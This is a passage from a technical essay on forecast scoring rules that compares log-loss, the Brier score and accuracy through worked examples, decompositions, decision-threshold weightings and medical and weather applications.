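The forecast is never more than one percentage point from the truth, but the first term grows without limit as x shrinks.

| Forecast x, when the truth is 1% | Log-loss gap | Brier gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 0.00008 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.174 | 0.00010 |
| 10⁻⁴⁶ | 1.003 | 0.00010 |
| 10⁻⁴³⁷ | 10.0 | 0.00010 |

A rarer event and an even smaller x give forecasts that are closer still. A formula can easily produce a probability of 10⁻⁴⁶, though nobody would write one down by hand. For example, a bell curve gives about that probability to a value a little over 14 standard deviations above the mean.

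Selten objects to log-loss because it is "very difficult to judge how small a very small probability should be". A theorist usually has no good reason to say 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻¹⁰, yet if the event happens once, the log-loss is 11.5 nats higher for the forecast of 10⁻¹⁰.

McCutcheon replies that this hardly matters on average. Suppose a coin toss has a third outcome, "other", which covers landing on edge and flying off into space, and its true probability is 10⁻⁵. A forecast of 10⁻⁵⁰ has an expected gap of only about 0.001 nats per toss. The gap becomes large only for a forecast of something like ten to the power of minus a billion, and McCutcheon thinks anyone who gives that forecast deserves the penalty. When there are very many outcomes and all are improbable, as with the full results of a knockout tournament, he says forecasters usually have good reasons to prefer one small number to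 another.

The reply is right about averages, but Selten was thinking of two theories compared on one set of data. Suppose one theory gives a coin landing on its edge a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, its rival gives it 10⁻⁵, and the first theory is better at heads and tails by 0.01 nats per toss. A single coin on its edge then wipes out the lead the first theory built up over 1,150 tosses. That is bad luck, since the chance of an edge in so many tosses is about 1%, but the loss is so large because the first theory gave the edge a probability 100,000 times smaller than its rival did.

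The other complaint is that log-loss can't distinguish between forecasts that give zero probability to something that can happen. Any such forecast has infinite expected log-loss, whatever its other probabilities. Suppose the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.499, 0.001), and two forecasts are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.001, 0.999, 0). The first is nearly right and the second is badly wrong, but both have infinite expected log-loss. Their expected Brier scores, summed over the three outcomes, exceed that of the true probabilities by 0.000002 and 0.499 respectively.

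Selten says log-loss treats assigning zero probability to something extremely improbable as "an unforgivable sin", a value judgement he finds unacceptable. Shuford and colleagues, whose theorem is the main support for log-loss, had a similar concern in 1966. They thought an unbounded score was impossible to use in practice because a teacher cannot give a student a score of minus infinity.

McCutcheon defends the infinite penalty for giving zero probability to an event that happens. Someone who really gave an event zero probability would bet against it at any odds, and would keep doing so as she lost. Zeros are also easy to avoid. A forecaster who says one in a trillion instead of zero worsens her score on the other outcomes by almost nothing, and she loses only 27.6 nats if the event happens. A floor on the forecast probabilities does this automatically.

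This answer works well for a person giving her own probabilities. It is less convincing for Selten's economists, because a zero may be part of the theory being scored. If a theory gives an option zero probability and one player in a thousand chooses it, the scorer has to replace the zero with a small number, and the size of that number can decide which theory scores best.

### Is symmetry worth having?

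The argument over symmetry is older than Selten's paper. Friedman (1983), in *Effective Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts*, wanted the expected score to get steadily worse as the forecast moves away from the truth, by some measure of distance. He called such rules effective and showed that the quadratic rule is one of them. Nau (1985), in *Should Scoring Rules be “Effective”?*, replied that effectiveness gives a proper rule only a kind of transitivity, a property that log-loss lacks and that Nau considered hard to justify.

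Log-loss can produce a circular ranking of forecasters, which a distance cannot. For example, three forecasters give (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). Under log-loss, the first expects the second to do better than the third, because she expects their losses to exceed her own by 0.57 and 0.76 respectively. Likewise, the second expects the third to beat the first, and the third expects the first to beat the second. Under the Brier score, all these gaps are equal. But it is hard to say what harm the circle does, since each forecaster still expects to do best by reporting what she believes, and the circle concerns only her opinion of the other two.

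Nau was answering Friedman thirteen years before Selten's paper, so he doesn't address the argument from fairness. Lukits (2021) does, in *Symmetry and partial belief geometry*. He thinks a score should treat two theories differently when one makes much stronger claims than the other. A detective who clears a suspect lowers the probability of his guilt from 40% to zero, but under Bayes' theorem no amount of evidence can raise it from zero to 40%. The same asymmetry applies to forecasts. If you give 1% to something impossible, your expected log-loss rises by 0.01, but if you give 0% to something that has a 1% chance, your expected log-loss is infinite. The Brier gap is 0.0001 for both mistakes.

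The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has defended symmetry on other grounds. He says we think of inaccuracy as the distance between someone's beliefs and the ideal ones. If it mattered which end we measured from, he argues, we would have an intuition about it, and we have none. Lukits answers that the direction does matter when people change their minds.

He also shows that squared distance is an odd guide to how beliefs should change. Sherlock Holmes gives Mr R a probability of 1/3, Ms S 1/2 and Ms T 1/6, and then learns something that raises the chance of a male culprit to 1/2. Moving to the nearest beliefs by squared distance takes the same amount from each woman, leaving Ms S with 5/12 and Ms T with 1/12. Moving to the nearest by Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps the women at three to one, with 3/8 and 1/8. If Holmes had first divided the case against Ms T in two, according to whether the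 pound fell against gold that day, and given each half 1/12, squared distance would take equal amounts from three places instead of two and leave Ms S with 4/9. The probability of her guilt would then depend partly on how Holmes listed the possibilities, whereas with the Kullback–Leibler divergence it would still be 3/8.

Lukits finds the asymmetry of log-loss badly behaved when there are three or more outcomes, because no simple rule explains which direction should be penalized more. By his count, the Kullback–Leibler divergence lacks most of the properties one would expect of a measure of difference, and he doesn't conclude that log-loss is right.

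McCutcheon's objection to neutrality does not rely on probabilities near zero. One agent gives event A a probability of 1/2 when the true probability is 1/4. Another gives an unrelated event B a probability of 1/4 when the true probability is 1/2. By Selten's reasoning they are equally far from the truth, and their Brier gaps are equal. Now suppose each agent also forecasts the other event's probability exactly right. Over the four joint outcomes, the Brier gaps are 0.063 for the first agent and 0.078 for the second, though neither has made a new mistake. The log-loss gaps are 0.131 and 0.144 whether one event or both are scored.

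Selten could reply that neutrality applies to two forecasts of the same outcomes, with the truth and the forecast exchanged, and that the joint forecasts in this example aren't such a pair. The example is therefore consistent with his axiom, but it undermines the idea behind it, that the Brier gap measures how wrong somebody is, because adding a correct forecast about something else can change the gap.

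The choice between log-loss and the Brier score matters much less when probabilities are moderate. Forecasting 40% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.0204 to the expected log-loss, and forecasting 50% when the true probability is 40% adds 0.0201.

The Brier score is symmetric for errors in probability, but not necessarily for errors in other quantities. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) shows that many proper scores, including the quadratic one, can penalise underestimating a quantity more than overestimating it, or the reverse. For example, suppose a forecaster works in odds and the true odds are 1 to 1. Understating them as 0.5 to 1 means a probability of 33% and a Brier gap of 0.028, while overstating them by the same amount, as 1.5 to 1, means a probability of 60% and a gap of 0.010.

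### Murphy's decomposition

Most people who use the Brier score have never heard of neutrality. They like it because it is bounded and because it is the mean squared error that every statistics student learns. Its expected loss gap depends only on the size of the error, so a 10-point error costs 0.01 at 50% and 0.01 at 15%. (For rare events this is a drawback, since the difference between 1% and 0.1% hardly registers.)

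The Brier score also splits into parts, and Brier saw the need for this in 1950. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained after 7% of the forecasts below 20% and after only half of those at 80% or more, so he said the forecaster should adjust his scale. But he added that matching probabilities to frequencies isn't enough, because the most useful forecasts are near 0 and 100%.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy turned this into a formula in 1973, which *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) describes as the first decomposition of a score. Group the cases by forecast, as with log-loss earlier. Let group k contain a share wₖ of the cases, with forecast qₖ and observed frequency fₖ, and let f be the base rate. Then

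mean Brier score = Σwₖ(qₖ − fₖ)² − Σwₖ(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first term is reliability, which measures miscalibration, so lower is better. The second is resolution. The third, usually called uncertainty, is the score of the best constant forecast.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability to 60 events, of which 9 happen, and a 70% probability to 40 events, of which 22 happen. The base rate is 31%, and the observed frequencies in the two groups are 15% and 55%.

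| Term | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.15² | 0.0105 |
| Resolution | 0.6 × 0.16² + 0.4 × 0.24² | 0.0384 |
| Uncertainty | 0.31 × 0.69 | 0.2139 |
| Mean Brier score | 0.0105 − 0.0384 + 0.2139 | 0.1860 |

Her overconfidence at 70% accounts for most of the reliability term. Had she said 15% and 55%, she would have scored 0.1755.

Resolution doesn't depend on whether forecasts point in the right direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes the extreme case of a forecaster who gives a probability of 0 whenever the event happens and 1 whenever it doesn't. Her resolution is perfect because her forecasts separate the two kinds of case completely, but her reliability term and Brier score are both 1.

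*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every strictly proper score, including log-loss, can be decomposed this way, so the decomposition is a weaker argument for the Brier score than it looks. The Brier score's advantage over log-loss is convenience. Its terms are squared distances that you can read off a chart of forecasts against frequencies, and they stay finite when an event happens in a group whose forecast probability was zero.

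Researchers still disagree about how to calculate the terms when the forecasts all differ slightly and the groups are tiny. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) proposes recalibrating the forecasts first, pooling neighbouring forecasts wherever the observed frequency would otherwise fall as the forecast rises. Miscalibration is then the original score minus the recalibrated score, and resolution is the constant forecast's score minus the recalibrated score. In the example, these are 0.1860 − 0.1755 and 0.2139 − 0.1755, the same as before.

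### Common misreadings

The Brier score's familiarity encourages people to read too much into it. Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, describes five such mistakes he finds in clinical research. He tests them in simulations where he sets the true risks, so he knows what a perfect prediction is. For two of the simulations, he fits models of smoking and osteoporosis to US health survey data and treats the fitted risks as the true ones.

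| True risks | Predictions | Median Brier score, 1,000 cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100% | Exact | 0.167 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100% | Random errors of up to 20 points | 0.179 |
| Clustered around 50% | Exact | 0.200 |
| Smoking (26% smoke) | Exact | 0.168 |
| Osteoporosis (7% have it) | Exact | 0.054 |
| Osteoporosis | 10 points too high | 0.064 |

Even a model that gives every patient's exact risk has a Brier score well above 0, because the outcomes are still uncertain. A score of exactly 0 means that the model predicted only 0 or 100% and was right every time, which in medicine more likely points to a mistake in the analysis than to a perfect model.

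A worse model can get a lower Brier score than a better one when the two are scored on different outcomes. The osteoporosis predictions that are 10 points too high score far better than the exact predictions for smoking. This can happen even when the base rates match. The evenly spread and clustered risks both average 50%, but the flawed predictions for the first score better than the exact predictions for the second. Moving the true risk from 10% to 20% raises a perfect forecaster's expected score by 0.07, seven times the 0.01 that a 10-point error adds.

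A low Brier score also doesn't show good calibration. Hoessly compared two sets of predictions for evenly spread risks, one always 10 percentage points too high and the other 10 points off in a random direction. Both had a median score of 0.176. He capped predictions at 100%, so the first set overstated the average risk by 9.5 points rather than 10, while the second set got the average right.

The remaining two mistakes concern f(1 − f), the score of the best constant forecast. One is to conclude that a model is useless because it scores close to f(1 − f). The exact osteoporosis predictions beat it by only 0.011. The other is to conclude that a model is flawed because it scores worse than f(1 − f). When Hoessly drew true risks evenly between 0 and 20% and took 300 cases, the exact predictions scored worse than the base rate in 6% of simulations. He cites a review in which a quarter of clinical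 prediction models had samples of about 350 or fewer.

These warnings also apply to log-loss, but in one of Hoessly's examples the two scores rank the models differently. An event has a 10% chance of happening, and one model predicts 0% while another predicts 25%. The first model has the better expected Brier score, 0.1 compared with 0.1125. Hoessly suspects that most people would prefer the 25% forecast. It also has the better expected log-loss, 0.40 compared with infinity for the 0% forecast.

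## The case for scoring by decisions, with accuracy as an example

The case for scoring by decisions is that a forecast is worth whatever it saves the people who act on it, so a score should measure that saving. A council deciding whether to grit a road, for example, needs to know only whether the chance of ice is high enough to send out the lorries. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace the standard model of such decisions to a 1922 paper by Ångström on weather warnings. Brier himself worked on the problem with Thompson in 1955.

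### One user and one threshold

Suppose gritting a road costs £2,000 whether or not ice forms, and leaving an icy road ungritted costs £10,000 in accidents that gritting would have prevented. If the chance of ice is p, doing nothing costs £10,000 × p on average, so gritting is cheaper when p is above 0.2. This threshold, c, is the cost of gritting divided by the avoidable loss.

We can score a forecast for this council by comparing what the council paid with what it would have paid had it known the weather. Gritting a road that stays clear wastes £2,000. Failing to grit an icy road costs £10,000 instead of £2,000, an excess of £8,000. In units of the avoidable £10,000 loss, the excess cost is c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss. The score is the average excess cost over many nights.

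This score is proper, because a council that believes the probability is p does best by gritting when p is above 20%. But it isn't strictly proper, because forecasts of 25% and 90% both lead to gritting and so always get the same score.

### Every proper score as a crowd of users

For yes/no events, every proper score turns out to be a weighted total of these excess costs over users with different thresholds. The proof starts from the condition used earlier to show that log-loss is the only local score. Let L₁(q) be the loss of a forecast q if the event happens and L₀(q) the loss if it doesn't. At the honest forecast a tiny change makes no difference to the expected loss, so

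p L₁′(p) + (1 − p) L₀′(p) = 0

Rearranging, −L₁′(p)/(1 − p) equals L₀′(p)/p. Call their common value w(p). It is never negative, because a higher forecast can't be worse when the event happens. If a perfect forecast has a loss of zero, adding up the slopes gives

L₁(q) = ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, from c = q to 1

L₀(q) = ∫ c w(c) dc, from c = 0 to q

We can interpret c as a user's threshold for acting. If the event happens, the users with thresholds above q failed to act, and each has an excess loss of 1 − c. If it doesn't happen, the users with thresholds below q acted for nothing, and each has an excess loss of c. The function w gives the weight of each threshold, which can be large because many users share that threshold or because the users who share it have a lot at stake.

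Shuford and colleagues found a version of this formula in 1966, and Leonard Savage gave another in 1971. Mark Schervish recognised in 1989 that the formula adds up the losses from many decision problems. Gneiting and Raftery later proved a rigorous version that also covers scores with jumps.

The choice of weights determines the score. If w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), the first integral becomes the integral of 1/c from q to 1, which is −ln q.

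| Score | Weight w(c) | Loss if the event happens | Loss if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-loss | 1/(c(1 − c)) | −ln q | −ln(1 − q) |
| Brier score | 2 at every c | (1 − q)² | q² |
| 1 − accuracy | all at c = ½, total 2 | 1 if q is below ½ | 1 if q is above ½ |

Accuracy counts only the user for whom a false alarm and a miss are equally bad. The Brier score counts every threshold equally, so thresholds between 40% and 60% count for twice as much as those between 10% and 20%. Log-loss spreads its weight evenly over the log-odds of the threshold c, ln(c/(1 − c)), so those two ranges count equally.

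The same reasoning explains the expected loss gap. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the forecast misleads only users with thresholds between p and q. Each such user, with threshold c, loses |c − p| on average, and the gap is the weighted total of these losses. On a single outcome, the 11.5-nat difference in loss between Selten's forecasts of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰ comes entirely from imagined users who would act at a probability between one in 100,000 and one in ten billion.

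This reading works only for two outcomes. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) explains that with three or more outcomes, the scores can't be built from a comparably simple set of basic ones.

### The beta family

Since a score is a choice of weights, anyone can design one. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, proposed the family

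w(c) = c^(α − 1) × (1 − c)^(β − 1)

When α and β are both 0, the score is log-loss, and when both are 1, it is half the Brier score. As they increase together, the weight concentrates on thresholds near 50%, and in the limit, after rescaling, the score is 1 minus accuracy. Setting both to −½ gives a score implicit in boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak classifiers. This score puts even more weight on extreme thresholds than log-loss does.

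Unequal values of α and β move the weight to one side. When both are large, the weight concentrates around α/(α + β), so a ratio of 3 to 7 suits users who act at a probability of about 30%. Buja and colleagues call this tailoring and proposed it mainly for fitting models. There is little reason to tailor if the model has the right form, because minimising log-loss is already an efficient way to fit it. A model of the wrong form cannot fit well everywhere, and the weights determine where it fits better.

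Their first example, borrowed from Hand and Vinciotti, has two predictors and a probability surface shaped like a spiral staircase. The lines where the true probability is 30% and 50% are both straight, but they aren't parallel. Logistic regression can draw only parallel lines. When it was fitted by log-loss to 4,000 simulated points, its 30% line was nearly parallel to the true 50% line, but fitting with weights centred on 30% brought it close to the true 30% line.

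On real data the gain was smaller. Buja and colleagues predicted diabetes in 724 women from a data set on the Pima people. They fitted ordinary logistic regression on 200 random splits of the data, and a version with weights centred on 90% on another 200. The tailored model had significantly lower costs for a user with a threshold of 95%. At 90% the difference was borderline, and at 50% the tailored model was marginally worse. So tailoring can help users with extreme thresholds, but log-loss did not do much worse in this example.

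### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy is the most popular score of this kind. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the three, more than half of the papers on yes/no classification reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% used a proper score such as the Brier score or log-loss.

Accuracy doesn't depend on how confident a forecaster is, so it can rank forecasters differently than log-loss does. Suppose three forecasters answer ten yes/no questions, five of which turn out yes. Ann says 80% or 20% every time and is on the right side of 50% eight times, missing one yes and one no. Bob picks the same sides but says 99% or 1%. Cara says 99.9% or 0.1% and makes one mistake, giving 0.1% to a question that turns out yes.

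| Forecaster | Accuracy | Log-loss | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 80% | 0.500 | 0.160 |
| Bob | 80% | 0.929 | 0.196 |
| Cara | 90% | 0.692 | 0.100 |

Ann and Bob are equally accurate, but Bob's log-loss is worse than the 0.693 he would get by forecasting 50% every time. Cara ranks above Ann on accuracy and Brier score but below her on log-loss. Whether Cara is the better forecaster depends on who is using the forecasts.

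Accuracy can be useless for rare events. If an event happens in 10 of 1,000 cases, someone who always says no is 99% accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives 40 cases a 20% risk, and 8 of them have the event. She gives the other 960 a 0.2% risk, and 2 of them have it. None of her forecasts is above 50%, so her accuracy is also 99%, but her log-loss is 0.034, against 0.056 for always saying 1%. With a constant 1% forecast, a doctor who treats at a risk of 5% treats nobody and misses all 10 cases, for an excess loss of 9.5 in units of the avoidable loss. With the better forecasts he has 32 false alarms and 2 misses, for an excess loss of 3.5.

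Accuracy is the right measure for someone who must make a yes-or-no decision in each case and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. Flores and colleagues think the two are seldom equally bad. In criminal sentencing, treating them as equal would mean that a wrongful imprisonment is no worse than a wrongful release. In screening for prostate cancer, the two mistakes are a missed cancer that may kill and an unnecessary treatment that may cause impotence. Patients probably wouldn't weigh these equally, or all weigh them the same way.

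### Plotting cost against threshold

Instead of averaging over users, one can plot the excess cost of a forecaster at every threshold and look. Ehm and colleagues call this plot a Murphy diagram, because Allan Murphy drew similar ones in 1977. For the forecasters above, three points on each curve are:

| Excess cost per question | c = 5% | c = 50% | c = 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
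| Bob | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Cara | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.010 |

Ann's curve is never above Bob's, and every proper score is a weighted total of the losses at each threshold, so no proper score can put Bob ahead of her. Cara does better than Ann at thresholds above one-sixth. Ann does better from there down to about 0.1%, because a user who would act at a small risk suffers most from Cara's one confident miss. Ann gets a better log-loss than Cara only because log-loss gives these cautious users so much weight.

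The area under the curve in the diagram is half the Brier score. If the horizontal axis is instead the log-odds of the threshold, the area is the log-loss.

Dominance is rare in practice, as an example from Ehm and colleagues with ten artificial forecasters and 21 events suggests. One forecaster dominates two others, another dominates one, and no other pair has a clear winner. The forecaster with the lowest loss over a wide range of thresholds is not the best for users who act at a risk between 2% and 4%. Conclusions can therefore vary greatly from one proper score to another, as Merkle and Steyvers found in *Choosing a Strictly Proper Scoring Rule* (2013).

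Ehm and colleagues compared recession forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a panel of US economists, with those from a statistical model based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Over 186 quarters, the economists' cost curve was lower at every threshold. But the 95% confidence bands for the difference excluded zero only at small thresholds, so the data clearly favour the economists only for users who would act on a small chance of recession.

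Medical researchers use a close relative called the decision curve, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. It shows the net benefit at each threshold:

net benefit = true positives/N − (false positives/N) × c/(1 − c)

The factor c/(1 − c) is the harm of one needless treatment, measured in missed cases. At a threshold of 5% it is 1/19, because someone who treats at that risk accepts 19 needless treatments to catch one case. In the example with 10 events in 1,000, the better forecasts have a net benefit of 0.0063 at this threshold, compared with zero for treating nobody and −0.042 for treating everybody. Net benefit equals the base rate minus (excess cost)/(1 − c), so it only restates the excess cost in different units.

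Readers often find decision curves confusing. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests labelling the axes "benefit" and "preference". It recommends a model if it has the highest benefit across a range of preferences. A cautious doctor and a less cautious one can then choose the same model even if they disagree about when to treat.

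### Which thresholds should count?

Users of decision curves object that proper scores give weight to preferences that nobody has. In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (2017), Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers examined four common clinical situations and found that the Brier score ranked tests or models inappropriately in each. One situation was a choice between two tests when catching cases matters more than avoiding false alarms.

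Suppose 10% of patients have a cancer. Test A detects 95% of the cancers and gives a negative result for 60% of the healthy patients. Test B detects only half of the cancers but gives a negative result for 95% of the healthy patients. Converting each result to the correct probability gives a 21% risk of cancer after a positive result on A and a 53% risk after a positive result on B.

| Score | Test A | Test B |
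| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score | 0.080 | 0.071 |
| Log-loss | 0.262 | 0.259 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.055 | 0.045 |

A doctor who orders a biopsy at a risk of 10% should choose test A, but test B gets a clearly better Brier score and a slightly better log-loss. Both tests give correct probabilities, so calibration doesn't explain the disagreement. Test B scores better because it is better for users who act only at high risks, and both scores take those users into account.

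Other popular measures are no better. The F1 score, which combines the share of positive results that are correct with the share of cases found, is 0.34 for test A and 0.51 for test B. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, describe a similar case in cancer detection, in which F1 was highest for a more specific test while net benefit was highest for the most sensitive one.

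Flores and colleagues accept the criticism but don't conclude that doctors should abandon proper scores. They propose averaging the excess loss only over thresholds someone might reasonably use. For a range from a to b, they replace every forecast below a with a and every forecast above b with b, then calculate the Brier score or log-loss as usual. Subtracting the score of a perfect forecaster with the same replacements leaves the excess loss within the range. (Their printed formula for the Brier score lacks a factor of one-half, but this doesn't affect rankings.) The resulting score is proper but not strictly proper, because it ignores thresholds outside the range.

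Flores and colleagues tried this on models that predict breast cancer. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high enough risk, but guidelines have put the threshold at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The team compared two logistic regressions with two versions of XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees, and trained one of the XGBoost versions with a 2% threshold in mind.

| Model | Log-loss, all thresholds | Log-loss, 1.66% to 3% |
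| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression without breast density | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
| Logistic regression with breast density | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.155 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost trained for 2% | 0.193 | 0.0123 |

The model with the worst overall score is the best for the decision about tamoxifen, by about 20%. Modest changes to the range didn't alter this result. However, it comes from only one data set, and the model's poor overall score is a reason not to use its probabilities for anything else.

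The range should also be fixed before anyone sees the results, or researchers could choose the one in which their own model does best. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, a 2026 study of breast cell samples, plots the decision curve from 5% to 95% but interprets it only between 5% and 30%, a range specified in advance. At 5% a missed cancer counts 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral, and at 30% it counts 2.33 times as much.

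Flores and colleagues give a reason against averaging net benefit itself over a range of thresholds, though that seems simpler. Decision curves count each correctly treated patient as 1, whatever the threshold. But patients who demand a high risk before accepting treatment presumably mind its side effects more, so they gain less from it even when they have the disease. Excess cost accounts for this, because a miss costs 1 − c, which is smaller for these patients.

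### When nobody knows the users

All of these methods require some information about the decisions. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, separates users who can describe their decision in advance from those who can't. The second group can't compare forecasts by results, and by the time a decision arrives it is too late to switch suppliers. He argues that they need a general measure and recommends the likelihood, which ranks forecasts in the same order as log-loss. He rejects the Brier score because of how it scores forecasts of a 10% event, the same example Hoessly uses.

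Ehm and colleagues also describe forecasters who can't know their users' costs. A national weather centre serves many communities, and companies may keep their costs confidential. They advise such forecasters to draw the Murphy diagram rather than pick one score. The diagram is enough to choose a forecaster when one curve is lowest everywhere, but when the curves cross, the choice still requires weights.

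The strongest formal argument for log-loss in this situation comes from Painsky and Wornell (2018). *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function* proves that, for yes/no events, the expected gap in any smooth, convex proper score is at most a constant times the expected gap in log-loss. (Convex means that the loss curves upwards as the forecast changes.) This follows from the weights, because if one score's weight is never more than k times another's, its gap is never more than k times the other's. Log-loss has a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which is at least 4 everywhere, and the Brier score has a weight of 2, so the Brier gap is at most half the log-loss gap. A small Brier gap doesn't limit the log-loss gap, which can still be infinite.

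The theorem depends heavily on its convexity requirement, which stops a score's weight from growing faster than 1/c as c approaches zero. The weight of log-loss grows at that rate. The weight of boosting loss grows faster, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Log-loss is therefore a safe choice among scores that give extreme thresholds no more weight than it does, which is a weaker claim than "universal" suggests.

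The theorem doesn't cover a user with a single threshold either, because her score jumps, but a separate argument does. A misleading forecast raises her expected loss by at most |p − q| times her avoidable loss. Because the log-loss gap is at least 2(p − q)², |p − q| is at most the square root of half the gap. If a forecaster's average gap is 0.005, no user loses more than 5% of her avoidable loss per case, whatever her threshold. For the council, that is £500 a night. But the Brier score gives an equally good guarantee, because its gap is (p − q)².

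Log-loss serves users better than the Brier score when they act at very low probabilities and have a great deal to lose. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance, a precaution costs a thousandth of the avoidable loss, and the forecast is 0%. A user who relies on the forecast takes no precaution and loses, on average, ten times what the precaution would have cost. Yet the forecast's expected Brier score is only 0.0001 worse than that of a correct 1% forecast, a difference too small to matter in most comparisons.

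*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) studies a forecaster who makes a long series of forecasts for someone whose goals are unknown. It proves that good calibration guarantees that every such user does at least about as well as they would by relying on the base rate alone, but optimising a single score, such as the Brier score, does not.

Log-loss has the same limitation, as this example shows. Half of all cases have a 5% risk, and the forecaster says 5%. The other half have a 45% risk, and she says 60%. Her log-loss is 0.466, much better than the 0.562 she would get by always giving the base rate of 25%. But someone who acts when the forecast is at least 55% would do better with the base rate. He would never act, which is right because the risk is never above 45%. With her forecasts, he would act in half of the cases, and his average loss per case would rise by 5% of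 the loss that acting can avoid. If she said 45% instead of 60%, nobody would do worse with her forecasts than with the base rate.

Using log-loss amounts to guessing that unknown users' thresholds are spread evenly over log-odds. The thresholds in this section are mostly low, from 1.66% for tamoxifen to 30% at the top of the range in the study of cell samples. The Brier score gives 3% of its weight to thresholds below 3%, while log-loss gives them 25% if we count only thresholds between 0.1% and 99.9%. Log-loss therefore suits preventive medicine and disaster planning better. But its weights are symmetrical, so it counts a person who won't act until she is 99.9% sure as heavily as one who acts at 0.1%, and people who wait for that much certainty seem to be less common.

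The least realistic assumption is that the spread of users' decision thresholds continues without limit. Log-loss gives about as much weight to thresholds between one in a billion and one in a million as to those between 3% and 97%, though far fewer decisions depend on such small probabilities. If the scorer replaces every forecast below 0.1% with 0.1%, log-loss no longer counts users with thresholds below that floor. The scorer can therefore base the floor on the smallest probability at which any likely user of the forecasts would act differently.

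## Confident errors, zero probabilities and unseen outcomes

Log-loss has no upper limit, so a scorer needs to set a floor on forecast probabilities. The table shows a forecaster's loss on a yes/no question as she grows more confident in one side.

| Probability given to one side | Log-loss if right | Log-loss if wrong | Brier score if right | Brier score if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
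| 0.9 | 0.1054 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.810 |
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.980 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 6.91 | 0.000001 | 0.998 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 |

When a forecast is wrong, each extra nine in its stated probability (0.9, 0.99, 0.999) adds ln 10, or about 2.303, to the log-loss. Under the Brier score, going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.17 to the penalty, and all the later nines together add less than 0.02.

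Log-loss and the Brier score require fairly similar levels of accuracy to justify a forecast of 99% instead of 90%. Under log-loss, saying 99% lowers a forecaster's loss by 0.095 nats each time she is right and raises it by 2.303 when she is wrong. About 24 hits therefore offset one miss, and 99% is the better forecast if she is wrong less than 4.0% of the time. Under the Brier score, it lowers her loss by 0.0099 when she is right and raises it by 0.170 when she is wrong, so about 17 hits offset one miss and 99% is better if she is wrong less than 5.5% of the time.

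A single miss can make up a much larger share of a forecaster's total under log-loss than under the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster has answered 100 questions at 80% confidence and got 80 of them right, for a total log-loss of 50.0 and a total Brier score of 16.0. She then gets one more question wrong.

| Probability she gave to the wrong side | Miss as a share of total log-loss | Miss as a share of total Brier score |
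| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 8.4% | 5.8% |
| 0.9999 | 15.5% | 5.9% |
| 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ | 40.8% | 5.9% |

If she had given it 100%, her log-loss would be infinite regardless of her other 100 answers, a result Selten found unacceptable.

One defence of log-loss is that it penalises extreme forecasts very little when they are justified. If a forecaster's 99.99% forecasts fail once in 10,000 times, each failure adds a penalty of 9.21, which averages 0.0009 per forecast. If they fail once in 100 times, her mean log-loss is 0.092, which is 65% higher than if she had said 99%. Her mean Brier score is only 1% higher. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that log-loss may be the right choice for forecasts that trigger public alarms, because overconfidence in them can lead to deaths.

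Understating a tiny probability adds little to the expected log-loss, as McCutcheon points out. This is because dividing an outcome's forecast probability by m adds p ln m to the expected log-loss, where p is the outcome's true probability, as long as the forecaster doesn't give the freed probability to other outcomes. *Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners* (2024) gives an example with outcomes of probability 0.5 and 0.05, where halving the larger probability adds as much expected loss as dividing the smaller one by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

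A heavy penalty also does not deter a forecaster who only wants to come first. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a series of coin tosses in which every coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, depending on a single hidden fair toss. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and has a log-loss of 0.693 per toss. A second forecaster bets on the heads bias and always says two-thirds. Her log-loss averages 0.637 if she guessed right and 0.868 if she didn't, so her expected loss is 0.752. This is worse than the honest forecaster's, but in a long contest she beats him half the time. If a third forecaster bets on tails, the honest forecaster almost never wins.

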